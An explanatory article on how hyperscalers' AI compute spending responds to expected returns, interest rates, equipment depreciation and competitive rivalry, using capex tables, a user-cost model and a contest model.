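# How AI compute investment responds to expected returns, interest rates and policy

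## What AI compute investment is and what it means for it to be elastic

AI compute investment is spending on the chips, servers, data centres and power supply that companies use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from a few hyperscalers, companies that own and run very large data centres, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, add up these five firms' reported capital expenditure (capex), the money they spend on long-lasting assets. The total was $155 billion in 2022, and company forecasts put it at about $755 billion for 2026. That is a rise from 0.6 to 2.4 percent of US GDP, well above the roughly 1.5 percent that telecommunications investment reached in the late 1990s.

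Firms decide how much to spend on AI compute based on the profits they expect, the cost of borrowing, and the taxes and rules they face. The elasticity of this spending measures how strongly it would change if one of those factors changed.

### Elasticity, and four ways to measure it

Elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by one percent. Suppose a firm owns 100 servers and increases its stock to 110 when the yearly cost of holding a server falls by 10 percent. The elasticity of its stock with respect to the holding cost is −1. Economists usually call a response elastic when this number, ignoring the sign, is larger than one, and inelastic when it is smaller.

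The same decision can produce very different elasticities, depending on what one measures. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, which corresponds to a useful life of four years. At that rate, the firm with 100 servers must buy 25 a year to replace those that wear out or go out of date. To reach 110 within a year it must buy 35, which is 40 percent more, and after that it settles at 27.5 a year. The elasticity of its yearly investment with respect to the holding cost is therefore −4 in the first year and −1 in the long run. Similarly, a firm that wants 10 percent fewer servers can cut one year's purchases by 40 percent. Large swings in capex can therefore result from modest changes in the amount of equipment firms want to own.

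Time also matters because firms order chips and sign building contracts long before they pay for them, so they can do little to change their spending within a single quarter. If the firm in the example closes only a third of the gap in the first year (the pace Wachter and Wachter assume for the industry from 2029), its purchases rise by 13 percent that year instead of 40 percent.

An elasticity estimated for one firm can be far too high for the whole industry. One firm can get more chips by outbidding its rivals, but all buyers together can get more only if factories produce more. And when one firm cuts back, another may take over its capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports, for example, that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre to its competitor Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

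Spending is a poor guide to how much computing power it buys. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, while hyperscaler capex grew by about 70 percent. Part of the difference comes from better chips, which have historically delivered about 30 percent more computing power per dollar each year. But prices can also rise. The cost of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by around 30 percent in the first months of 2026, so a renter with a fixed budget got less. If suppliers cannot deliver more, a rise in expected profits pushes up both spending and prices. The industry's dollar spending then looks elastic with respect to expected profits over a year or two, even though the quantity of computing power hardly responds.

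### The spending record

Wachter and Wachter give the following capex figures, in billions of dollars.

| Year | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 31 | 5 | 155 |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 9 | 150 |
| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 44 | 39 | 7 | 226 |
| 2025 | 132 | 91 | 65 | 72 | 21 | 381 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 200 | 180 | 175 | 135 | 65 | 755 |
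| 2027 (estimate) | 285 | 255 | 250 | 195 | 105 | 1,090 |

Spending was flat in 2023, then rose by 51 percent in 2024 and 69 percent in 2025. The 2026 forecast implies a further rise of 98 percent. The figures up to 2025 come from company accounts. Those for 2026 rest mostly on guidance, which is a company's public forecast of its own future spending or results. Microsoft gives no annual guidance in its filings, so Wachter and Wachter use analysts' compilations instead. The 2027 estimates are even less certain. No firm had issued guidance for that year when Wachter and Wachter wrote in June 2026, so they estimated spending from disclosed contracts, lease commitments and capacity targets.

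Actual spending has since outpaced the forecast. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks four of the five firms, excluding Oracle. The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, and over $515 billion in the first nine months. Their guidance for the whole of 2026 changed as follows.

| Guidance for 2026, $ billion | January | July | October |
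|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140+ (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640+ | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Wachter and Wachter expected the same four firms to spend $690 billion. If Oracle still spends the $65 billion they expected, the five firms will spend roughly $785–805 billion in 2026. Amazon and Alphabet have both told investors that their spending will rise again in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four firms will likely spend a combined $1 trillion.

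Guidance can be a misleading measure of what firms want. In October, Microsoft made a small cut of $5 billion to its guidance because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, which doesn't suggest that the company wanted less.

### What the totals mix together

Capex covers everything long-lasting that a company buys. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion of capex, or about 65 percent. The rest went to Amazon's other businesses, including its warehouses. AWS itself hosts ordinary websites and company databases as well as AI models.

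The measured size of the boom depends on how one treats this ordinary spending. Wachter and Wachter count all $155 billion spent in 2022 as AI investment before the boom, while acknowledging that it includes retail logistics, offices and older cloud services. If a constant $150 billion a year were instead treated as ordinary spending, the remainder would have grown eightfold, from $76 billion in 2024 to $605 billion in 2026, while the unadjusted total a little more than triples. Any elasticity computed from these growth rates also depends on which treatment is used. The true growth rate is presumably somewhere between the two.

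Spending on AI chips serves several purposes. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google assigns about half of its machine-learning compute to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies using Google's own models. Outside estimates for mid-2025 suggest that Meta used about half of its compute for the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements. These systems already earn money, so Meta would have reason to keep buying chips for them even if it lost confidence in chatbots.

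### How much goes to training and research

Leading AI developers spend half or somewhat more of their compute budgets on training and research, according to the best recent estimates. Most of the rest goes to inference, which means running finished models for users. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference in 2025. That is consistent with a projection, cited by Epoch AI, of about $9 billion in R&D compute spending for 2025, and with separate press reports of about $16 billion in total cloud compute spending. The R&D share was higher in 2024, when OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI, $1.8 billion on inference.

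Anthropic's compute spending leans further towards research. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, according to its IPO prospectus. Most of that went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers, as Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. This split is better evidence than most because it comes from the company itself, though even the company's figure for serving customers is an estimate.

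Only a small part of R&D compute spending pays for the final training run, the one that produces the released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the estimated cost of final runs with the R&D compute spending that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed when they listed their shares. They estimated each run's cost from the number of calculations it needed, the speed of the chips, the fraction of that speed a developer achieves in practice, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Final runs came to about 23 percent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai. An earlier estimate put OpenAI's share at about 10 percent in 2024. The margins of error are wide, but all three companies spent most of the money on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released.

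None of this gives the R&D share of compute for the whole industry. If the five largest developers had under half of the world's AI compute and used half to two thirds of it for R&D, their R&D took less than a quarter to a third of the world total at the end of 2025. Smaller developers' training would add to that. The split between R&D and inference matters for elasticity because inference capacity earns revenue from today's customers, while research capacity pays off only if later models sell, so the two may respond quite differently to a change in long-run expectations. Companies rarely disclose how they divide compute among uses. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that they track this and report it confidentially to governments.

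### What the totals leave out

Anthropic also illustrates the largest gap in the capex figures, which is that a company's capex leaves out the compute it rents. Anthropic rents nearly all its computing power, so its capex in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million, a small fraction of its compute bill. Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) counts $630 billion of compute contracts in the prospectus, 70 percent of which Anthropic cannot cancel. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The chips it rents appear in the capex of their owners, often Amazon or Google. Adding developers' compute bills to the hyperscalers' capex would therefore count the same equipment twice, but leaving developers out obscures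 who decided that the equipment was worth having.

The five-firm total excludes some owners. xAI and four smaller cloud firms that specialise in AI (CoreWeave, Crusoe, IREN and Lambda) spent about $17 billion in 2024 and $38 billion in 2025. When a hyperscaler rents from one of these firms, the rent counts as an operating expense, not as part of the hyperscaler's capex. The total also excludes Chinese companies. TrendForce, a market research firm, includes ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu in a nine-firm count that reaches $957 billion for 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion for 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

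Leases make investment still harder to measure. Microsoft includes finance leases, which work much like buying on credit, in its reported figure. Meta adds the principal it repays on such leases. For Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle, Wachter and Wachter use cash purchases alone. Fiscal years also differ, with Microsoft's ending in June and Oracle's in May. Firms have also signed leases that have not yet begun. Microsoft's grew from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $152 billion in similar obligations and another $924 billion in future purchase commitments. Meta has taken a 20 percent stake in data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029.

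If higher interest rates lead a firm to rent a data centre instead of building one, its capex falls but the amount of computing power it uses stays the same. An economist looking only at capex would conclude that the firm's investment is elastic with respect to interest rates over that period, even though its use of computing power, which is what most people care about, didn't change.

### Why no clean estimate exists

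Estimating an elasticity from past data requires cases in which one cause changed while the others stayed the same. The AI boom offers five large firms and three annual increases in spending, the last still partly a forecast, and nearly all the causes changed at once. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion, which gave every firm in the business a reason to expect more demand. Chips were also improving, rental prices were rising and competitors were announcing ever larger plans. Spending also affects its supposed causes, since a surge in orders raises chip prices and heavy borrowing can raise the cost of borrowing.

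Wachter and Wachter estimate that productivity would have to jump by a factor of about 2.7 to justify the observed investment. To get this number, they have to assume that the required return is unchanged and that firms, taken together, are not destroying value. They acknowledge that over-optimism or a race between rivals could have produced the same investment without any such jump. Because the calculation holds the required return fixed, it cannot show how spending would respond if that return changed.

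Four views of what sets the level of spending are compatible with these totals, and they imply different elasticities. The first is that expected returns set it. Firms add equipment until the return on one more unit just covers its user cost, the yearly cost of holding it, so spending follows profit forecasts and the cost of capital. The second is that rivalry matters more. Each firm spends what it thinks it needs to keep up with the others, so more expensive capital changes little as long as competitors keep building. The third is that outside finance sets the level. Capex now absorbs most of the hyperscalers' operating profits, so lenders and shareholders determine how much further it can grow. The fourth is that physical supply is the limit. The output of chips, memory and electricity fixes how much computing power firms can install in the next few years, and extra money mostly raises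 the price.

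## The view that expected returns set the level of spending

If hyperscalers buy equipment until one more unit would earn just enough to cover its user cost, their spending on AI compute depends on that cost and on how much they expect the equipment to earn. The main argument that expected earnings set the level of spending is that they can change far more than the user cost does. Central banks usually move interest rates by a few percentage points over several years, while Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in a single quarter of 2026.

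In October 2025 Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, said that data-centre spending was not "especially interest-sensitive", because companies base it on long-run assessments of what AI will do for productivity. The Fed had just cut its interest rate by 25 basis points (a quarter of a percentage point), and a reporter had asked whether further cuts might feed a bubble in AI investment (transcript in EconomicGreenfield, 2025). Ma (2025), in *Powell suggested tech giants fueling the AI boom and GDP hardly care*, quotes Powell as adding that "it's not about 25 basis points here or there". On the same day, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft reported $78 billion of capital expenditure for the quarter, 89 percent more than a year earlier, and Microsoft's finance chief said the company still had not caught up with demand.

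Powell's remark was about small changes in interest rates, and he gave no estimate of their effect. The standard theory of investment gives a numerical estimate for both small and large changes.

### From the user cost to the desired stock

The economist Dale Jorgenson built a theory of investment around the user cost in 1963. Consider a firm that spends one dollar on equipment. Let r be the yearly return its investors require, after inflation, and let δ (delta) be the fraction of its value that the equipment loses in a year. To satisfy investors, the dollar must turn into 1 + r dollars a year later. The equipment itself will then be worth 1 − δ, so what it earns during the year must make up the difference:

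earnings needed = (1 + r) − (1 − δ) = r + δ

This is the user cost per dollar of equipment. Jorgenson's full version also includes taxes and changes in the price of new equipment. Wachter and Wachter leave out taxes and hold the price constant, so δ has to cover everything that makes a chip lose value, including the arrival of better chips.

The next step is to find how much an extra dollar of equipment earns. Wachter and Wachter assume that the AI sector's yearly output, Y, follows a common textbook form:

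Y = z^(1−α) × K^α

Here K is the stock of equipment and z is productivity, which stands for everything else that makes the equipment's output more valuable, such as better models. The number α (alpha) lies between zero and one and measures how much equipment matters: one percent more equipment raises output by α percent. Because α is below one, each additional server adds less than the one before. The output from one more dollar of equipment is

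α × (z/K)^(1−α)

The firm should keep buying until this has fallen to the user cost:

α × (z/K)^(1−α) = r + δ

Solving for K gives the desired capital stock, K*, the amount of equipment at which one more unit would just pay for itself. Wachter and Wachter's version is

K* = z × (αΩ/(r + δ))^(1/(1−α))

The symbol Ω (omega) reflects the chance of another jump in productivity. This section assumes that firms expect none, so Ω equals 1.

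The desired stock rises in proportion to productivity, z. Its response to the user cost depends on α, which Wachter and Wachter set at one third. This makes the exponent 1.5, so a one percent rise in the user cost lowers the desired stock by about 1.5 percent, an elasticity of −1.5. The desired stock can still respond weakly to interest rates, because they make up only part of the user cost.

### What one percentage point does

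Wachter and Wachter assume a required return of 15 percent for AI equipment and 5 percent for ordinary capital such as factories and offices. Raising each by one percentage point has the following effect.

| | AI equipment | Ordinary capital |
|---|---|---|
| Required return (r) | 15% → 16% | 5% → 6% |
| Yearly loss of value (δ) | 25% | 7% |
| User cost (r + δ) | 40% → 41% | 12% → 13% |
| Change in desired stock | −3.6% | −11.3% |

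Most of the gap comes from depreciation. A firm that must recover a quarter of the purchase price every year already has a high user cost, so an extra point of interest raises that cost by only a small percentage. If ordinary capital lost 25 percent of its value a year but kept its 5 percent required return, the same one-point rise would lower the desired stock by only 4.8 percent. The rest of the gap comes from the higher return that investors demand from AI.

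This result holds for a change in percentage points, which is how people usually discuss interest rates. If the required return instead rises by one percent of its own level (from 15 to 15.15 percent for AI), the elasticities are almost the same, at −0.56 for AI equipment and −0.63 for ordinary capital.

Yearly purchases again change by a larger percentage than the stock. Suppose the desired stock of the firm with 100 servers falls by 3.6 percent. If the firm adjusts within a year, it buys 21.4 servers instead of 25, a drop of about 15 percent, and then buys 24.1 a year. If it closes only a third of the gap in the first year, its purchases fall by about 5 percent. A firm with ordinary capital normally replaces only 7 percent of its stock a year, so it could buy nothing for a year and still own more than it wants.

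In a boom, purchases are large compared with the existing stock, so a rise in the required return cuts them by a smaller percentage. On Wachter and Wachter's figures, the five large hyperscalers will own about $2.2 trillion of equipment at the end of 2027 if they spend $1,090 billion that year. If the required return rose by one percentage point before 2027, they would want about $79 billion less equipment. Cutting 2027 purchases by that amount would reduce them by 7 percent, and spending would still be 34 percent above the 2026 forecast, instead of 44 percent.

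The formula therefore supports Powell on small changes. A quarter-point cut in the required return raises the desired stock by about 0.9 percent, as would a 0.9 percent rise in productivity. The required return would have to rise from 15 to about 52 percent to cancel out the 2.7-fold rise in productivity that Wachter and Wachter infer from spending.

α is the least certain number in this calculation. One third is roughly capital's share of income in the whole economy, but a business that rents out chips uses far more equipment per worker. If α were two thirds, the exponent would be 3 and one extra point on the required return would lower the desired stock by 7 percent. The required return is also uncertain, though it matters less. Wachter and Wachter take theirs from a study by the investment firm Vanguard, which has a range of 10 to 25 percent. With α at one third, one extra point lowers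 the desired stock by 4.1 percent at the bottom of that range and 2.9 percent at the top.

### The productivity jump that spending implies

Wachter and Wachter get their figure of 2.7 by using the formula to infer productivity from the desired stock of equipment. If r and δ stay the same, the desired stock grows by the same multiple as productivity, so they only need to work out how many times as much equipment firms now want.

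They first estimate the stock of equipment before the boom. The five hyperscalers spent $155 billion in 2022. If that was just enough to replace a quarter of their equipment, the stock was worth 155/0.25 = $620 billion. Their spending from 2024 to 2027, including the forecasts, comes to $2,452 billion. Wachter and Wachter then make a simplifying assumption: firms expand to the new desired stock at once, in 2024, and afterwards only replace what wears out. If m is the ratio of the new stock to the old one, the four years of spending consist of replacing a quarter of the old stock, expanding by m − 1 times the old stock, and replacing a quarter of the new stock in each of the next three years:

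620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × m) = 2,452

The solution is m ≈ 2.7. In the model, a jump of this size immediately raises the output of existing equipment by 93 percent, and output reaches 2.7 times its old level only after firms have installed more equipment.

Most changes to the assumptions raise the result. Firms didn't expand all at once in 2024, and most of the spending comes late in the period. Adding each year's purchases to the depreciated stock gives 3.5 times the original equipment by the end of 2027. If half of the spending in 2022 went on warehouses, offices and other non-AI assets, and that part stayed constant, the same formula gives a multiple of 4.4 for the rest. A fall in the required return could explain only a small part of the spending. A drop from 15 to 10 percent would raise the desired stock by 22 percent, leaving a factor of about 2.2 to be explained by productivity.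 Wachter and Wachter argue that the required return has, if anything, risen.

They repeat the calculation for each firm separately, as if each expected to be the only survivor in 2027.

| Firm | Capex in 2022, $ billion | Capex 2024–2027, $ billion | Implied productivity jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 700 | 2.0 |
| Meta | 31 | 441 | 2.5 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 579 | 3.1 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 534 | 3.6 |
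| Oracle | 5 | 198 | 6.1 |

These differences may reflect the firms' starting points more than their managers' beliefs. Oracle had little equipment in 2022, so any serious entry into AI would produce a large multiple. Amazon's 2022 capex included a lot of warehouse spending, which lowers its multiple. Even so, every firm is investing as if productivity had at least doubled.

### How far to trust the inference

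Over-optimism or a race between rivals would make the inferred jump too large. Wachter and Wachter's example of over-optimism is the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s, when firms built far more than customers turned out to need. The inferred jump could also be too small, because cautious managers or firms protecting a monopoly would invest less than their beliefs warrant.

Early revenue from AI compute exceeds depreciation but falls short of the full user cost, which the theory requires it to cover. Azeem Azhar, a technology analyst, counted $25 billion of AI compute revenue outside China in the first quarter of 2026, against $21 billion of depreciation, according to Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*. In Wachter and Wachter's numbers, depreciation makes up 25 of every 40 cents of user cost, so $21 billion of depreciation implies a user cost of about $34 billion, before electricity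 and staff. This doesn't show that firms are overspending, because they buy equipment for the revenue it will earn over several years and revenue is growing fast. But they need that growth for the investment to be profitable.

Even if managers are investing rationally, the calculation shows what they believe about productivity, and they may be wrong. Independent measures of AI output don't settle whether they are right. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that US computing capacity for AI roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, and that AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000 percent a year. But they adjust for quality using benchmark scores, whose link to economic value they acknowledge is uncertain. Forecasts of the economic gains also vary widely. In Wachter and Wachter's mildest scenario, AI adds about 5 percent to US output by 2030. For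 contrast, they cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who in 2024 added up the tasks AI could perform and estimated a productivity gain of about 0.7 percentage points over ten years.

The timing of the spending is harder to reconcile with the theory. Economists usually assume that expanding quickly is costly, so firms spread an expansion over several years. After a single jump in productivity, the gap between the equipment firms have and the equipment they want is widest at the start, so investment should rise sharply and then slow. If firms had closed a third of the remaining gap to Wachter and Wachter's estimate of the desired stock each year from 2024, their spending would have been quite different from what they actually spent.

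| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a third of the gap each year | 504 | 475 | 456 | 443 |
| Actual and forecast spending | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |

Wachter and Wachter acknowledge this problem and leave it to future research, suggesting that manufacturing lead times and power supply may explain it. A defender of the expected-returns view could reply that productivity expectations jumped several times, as each generation of models turned out better than managers had expected. That is plausible, but if any rise in spending counts as proof that expectations rose, no pattern of spending could contradict the view. Testing it would require a measure of managers' expectations that doesn't come from spending.

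### How fast AI equipment loses value

Both the interest-rate effect and the inferred productivity jump depend on the depreciation rate, δ. The table shows the results of the same formulas at different depreciation rates, with a required return of 15 percent.

| Yearly loss of value (δ) | Implied productivity jump | Effect of one extra point of required return on the desired stock |
|---|---|---|
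| 15% | 2.2 | −4.8% |
| 25% | 2.7 | −3.6% |
| 33% | 3.0 | −3.0% |
| 50% | 3.4 | −2.3% |

Wachter and Wachter get the 15 percent rate from an alternative calculation that counts buildings and power supply, which last for decades, as a third of the cost. Faster depreciation implies a larger productivity jump because the $155 billion spent in 2022 would then have sustained a smaller stock, so the later spending represents a bigger expansion.

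Beliefs about the depreciation rate, δ, also affect how much firms want to buy. If managers expected chips to last four years and then learned that they last three, their desired stock would fall by about 25 percent, as much as if the required return had risen by more than eight percentage points.

The companies depreciate servers over five to six years. Before 2022, three to four years was normal. Microsoft and Alphabet then moved from four years to six, and Meta gradually reached five and a half. Amazon also reached six in 2024 but returned to five for some of its equipment in 2025, because AI technology was developing faster. Longer lives raise reported profits by spreading the cost of equipment over more years, so the changes attracted suspicion. The investor Michael Burry estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Fortune,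 2025). The research firm Alpine Macro replied that the software written for new chips also improves old ones. If managers use the same lives in their own planning, assuming six years instead of four would raise the desired stock by about 42 percent.

Graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips most AI runs on) lose value mainly because newer ones do the same work more cheaply. Physical wear is a minor issue. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that the operators of one US research cluster replaced fewer than one percent of their GPUs per year, and that cloud companies typically retire a GPU model seven to nine years after its launch.

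Prices of used chips should show how quickly this happens, but the evidence conflicts. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses eBay prices for two Nvidia chips. The V100 fell from $10,000 at its launch in 2018 to $60 in March 2026, an average loss of about 48 percent a year. The A100 fell from $12,000 in 2020 to $1,900, an average loss of about 27 percent a year. Losses accelerated with age, so a constant rate probably overstates depreciation in the first years and understates it later, although the price data begin only three or four years after launch. By contrast, Blockworks cites market reports that the A100 has kept most of its original value and that the H100, launched in 2022, has kept nearly 80 percent. The two sources disagree about the A100, but the H100 figure is easier to reconcile with *DumpsterCluster*, whose fitted price curve implies that the A100 still held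 about 73 percent of its value after four years.

Rental prices offer another test, and over the past year they have been higher than pessimists expected. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argued that the market for older chips was too small to support a life of five or six years. By December 2025 the rent for an H100 had fallen from more than $8 an hour to $2.10, which the article described as little more than the cost of running it. The article expected rents to fall further as Nvidia's more efficient Blackwell chips spread. Instead, an index of actual transactions was at $2.74 in mid-October 2026, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The December and October figures come from different indices, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's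 aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that the cloud company CoreWeave has also signed contracts for A100s that run into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch.

Older chips may be holding their value because they suit some kinds of work. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* finds that H100s can still offer the best value for some training jobs. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, extends the useful life of older GPUs, though Ornn sells data on this market. A shortage of new chips may also be raising the value of older ones, and the shortage may not last.

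AI hardware may stop being profitable well before it stops working. An analysis reported in Fortune (2026) puts its economic life at about three years, after which revenue no longer covers running costs, the purchase price and the cost of capital. According to the same analysis, an H100 returned 137 percent in its second year, so a chip may repay its owner quickly even if it earns little later. Wachter and Wachter's 25 percent rate looks reasonable as an average over a chip's life, but the rate was probably lower during the 2026 shortage.

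Compute used for research depreciates in a second way, because the models it produces lose their market faster than chips do. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked revenue on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. A leading model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks of its launch period and fell by 96 percent in a year, mostly because rivals released better models. But the market grew so quickly that the typical model still on sale after a year earned about as much as before. Companies that build models also carry what they learned into the next one, and that capability loses roughly 40 to 50 percent of its value a year. These rates may be too high for large companies with long contracts, since OpenRouter's customers switch more readily than most. Even so, a δ based on chips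 alone understates how quickly an investment in research must pay for itself.

δ is fixed in the formula, but the rental market suggests that it depends on demand. If customers lost interest in AI, old chips would lose their value sooner, and the user cost would rise just as expected earnings fell. A 20 percent fall in productivity alone would reduce the desired stock by 20 percent. If δ also rose from 25 to 33 percent, the desired stock would fall by 40 percent.

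## The view that rivalry makes firms spend whatever it costs

If firms care more about falling behind than about the return on an additional server, their spending could be much less sensitive to costs than the user-cost formula implies. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, takes this view in *Fed Fighting FOMO* (2026), where he writes that "there is FOMO among hyperscalers" (fear of missing out) and that "it doesn't matter what the Fed does". His evidence is that interest rates had risen in the months before May 2026 and were slowing housing and car sales, while forecasts of hyperscaler capex for 2027 kept rising.

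Those forecasts may have climbed because expected profits did. Anthropic's revenue had just tripled in a quarter, so we can't tell from Slok's observation whether fear of rivals or optimism about profits raised them. Apollo also has money at stake. Shontell (2026), in *Alphabet’s chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning*, names it among the private lenders financing the AI buildout, and a lender benefits if people believe demand for its loans will survive higher rates.

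### What executives say about underinvesting

In July 2024 an analyst asked Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, whether the hyperscalers might overbuild in the following year. Pichai replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting" (Alphabet, 2024). He argued that failing to be at the front would do much more harm, and that Alphabet could use any surplus equipment in its other businesses. The company's spending rose from $13 billion a quarter at the time to $44.9 billion a quarter two years later.

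Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar argument in September 2025. He said misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate" but "the risk is higher on the other side", because a company that built too slowly might miss superintelligence (AI that outperforms people). Fortune (2025) reports that Meta had recently committed at least $600 billion to the United States through 2028, which also covers its other US operations and new staff.

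Alphabet's president, Ruth Porat, repeated the point in October 2026, saying of investment, "By the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI to win*). But she also gave a commercial reason for the spending. An analyst at Jefferies had warned that cheap Chinese models would destroy much of the money invested in American AI. Porat called it "illogical" to think that Alphabet could have more demand than capacity and still fail to earn a return. Google's cloud revenue had grown by 82 percent in a year, which supports her argument for now, but a shortage of capacity today doesn't guarantee profits over the life of the equipment.

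All three executives had a motive to say these things because they need shareholders to accept the spending. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 6 percent the day after it raised its capex forecast in July 2026, and its quarterly free cash flow (cash from operations minus capex) had just turned negative for the first time since it went public. An executive in that position who privately thought the spending was excessive would be unlikely to say so.

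Admissions of risk are more informative. In December 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that every AI company, including his own, risked overextending itself, and that competition created "a lot of pressure to push things". In September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI said he was worried about the world's plans for building compute, though not about OpenAI's. Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble* collects both remarks. The industry can easily build too much if each firm worries only about other firms' plans.

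### A contest for a fixed prize

A simple model of the race is a contest in which n firms compete for a prize worth V, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of all the compute they buy. Let x be one firm's compute, X the total, and c the price of a unit. The firm's expected gain is

V × x/X − c × x

One more unit raises the firm's chance of winning by (X − x)/X². The firm should keep buying until that extra chance is worth only what the unit costs:

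V × (X − x)/X² = c

If the firms are identical, each buys X/n. Substituting this for x and multiplying both sides by X gives the total outlay:

c × X = (n − 1)V/n

Suppose five firms compete for a prize of $1 trillion and spend $160 billion each, or $800 billion in total. Each firm has a one-in-five chance of winning, worth $200 billion, so it expects a profit of $40 billion. If all five bought half as much compute, their chances would be the same and they would save $400 billion in total. But a firm that cut back alone would lose more in expected winnings than it saved.

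| | Total outlay, $ billion | Total compute (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Five firms, $1 trillion prize | 800 | 100 |
| Compute costs 10% more | 800 | 91 |
| Prize is 10% smaller | 720 | 90 |
| Only two firms compete | 500 | 63 |
| Ten firms compete | 900 | 113 |

When compute becomes 10 percent more expensive for everyone, the firms in this model buy about 9 percent less of it and spend the same amount. Rivalry makes their total spending insensitive to the price of compute (an elasticity of 0) but proportional to the prize, and so to expected returns (an elasticity of 1).

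Interest rates affect V, the present value of the winner's profits, because those profits arrive over many years. If the required return rises from 15 to 16 percent, a payment due in five years loses about 4 percent of its present value, and one due in ten years loses about 8 percent. Total outlay falls by the same percentage as V. Slok's conclusion that interest rates don't matter therefore doesn't follow from rivalry alone. Firms would also have to expect to win soon or ignore the time value of money.

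The model's $800 billion is close to what the five largest hyperscalers will probably spend in 2026, but only by coincidence, since nobody knows the value of the prize. The growth in spending is more informative. The five firms' capex roughly doubles in 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter's figures. In the model, the same five firms would double their total outlay only if the prize doubled. New entrants couldn't explain the increase, because even an unlimited number would raise the outlay by only a quarter. So if the contest describes the industry, most of the boom must still come from a large rise in what firms think they could win.

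### Changing the assumptions

The basic contest assumes that a losing firm loses only what it spent. Alphabet and Meta could also lose some of their existing profits from search and advertising. If each of the five firms would lose $250 billion of existing profits by failing to win, the difference between winning and losing is $1.25 trillion, and total outlay rises to $1 trillion, as much as the prize. Each firm expects to end up $200 billion worse off than before the race began, but it keeps spending because quitting would cost it $250 billion. This threat to existing profits is probably the best case for the claim that underinvesting is the greater risk. It also makes spending a little less sensitive to the prize, so a 10 percent smaller prize cuts outlay by 8 percent.

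Raising one firm's costs has a very different effect from raising every firm's costs. The next table shows how the original five-firm contest changes when compute becomes 10 percent more expensive for one firm, or when one firm can't spend more than $100 billion.

| Outlay, $ billion | Affected firm | Each of its four rivals | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 160 | 160 | 800 |
| One firm pays 10% more for compute | 118 | 169 | 795 |
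| One firm can spend at most 100 | 100 | 170 | 782 |

The firm that pays more cuts its outlay by 26 percent, while the industry's outlay falls by less than 1 percent. A researcher who compared this firm with its rivals would conclude that spending is highly elastic with respect to cost, even though a cost increase for every firm would leave total spending unchanged.

If each of the five firms had a limit of $100 billion, they would spend $500 billion in total. A 10 percent higher price or a 10 percent smaller prize would not change that, because each firm would still want to spend more than it could. Only a change in the firms' budgets would affect the total. Rivalry would then explain why the firms spend everything they can raise, and investors would decide how much they can raise.

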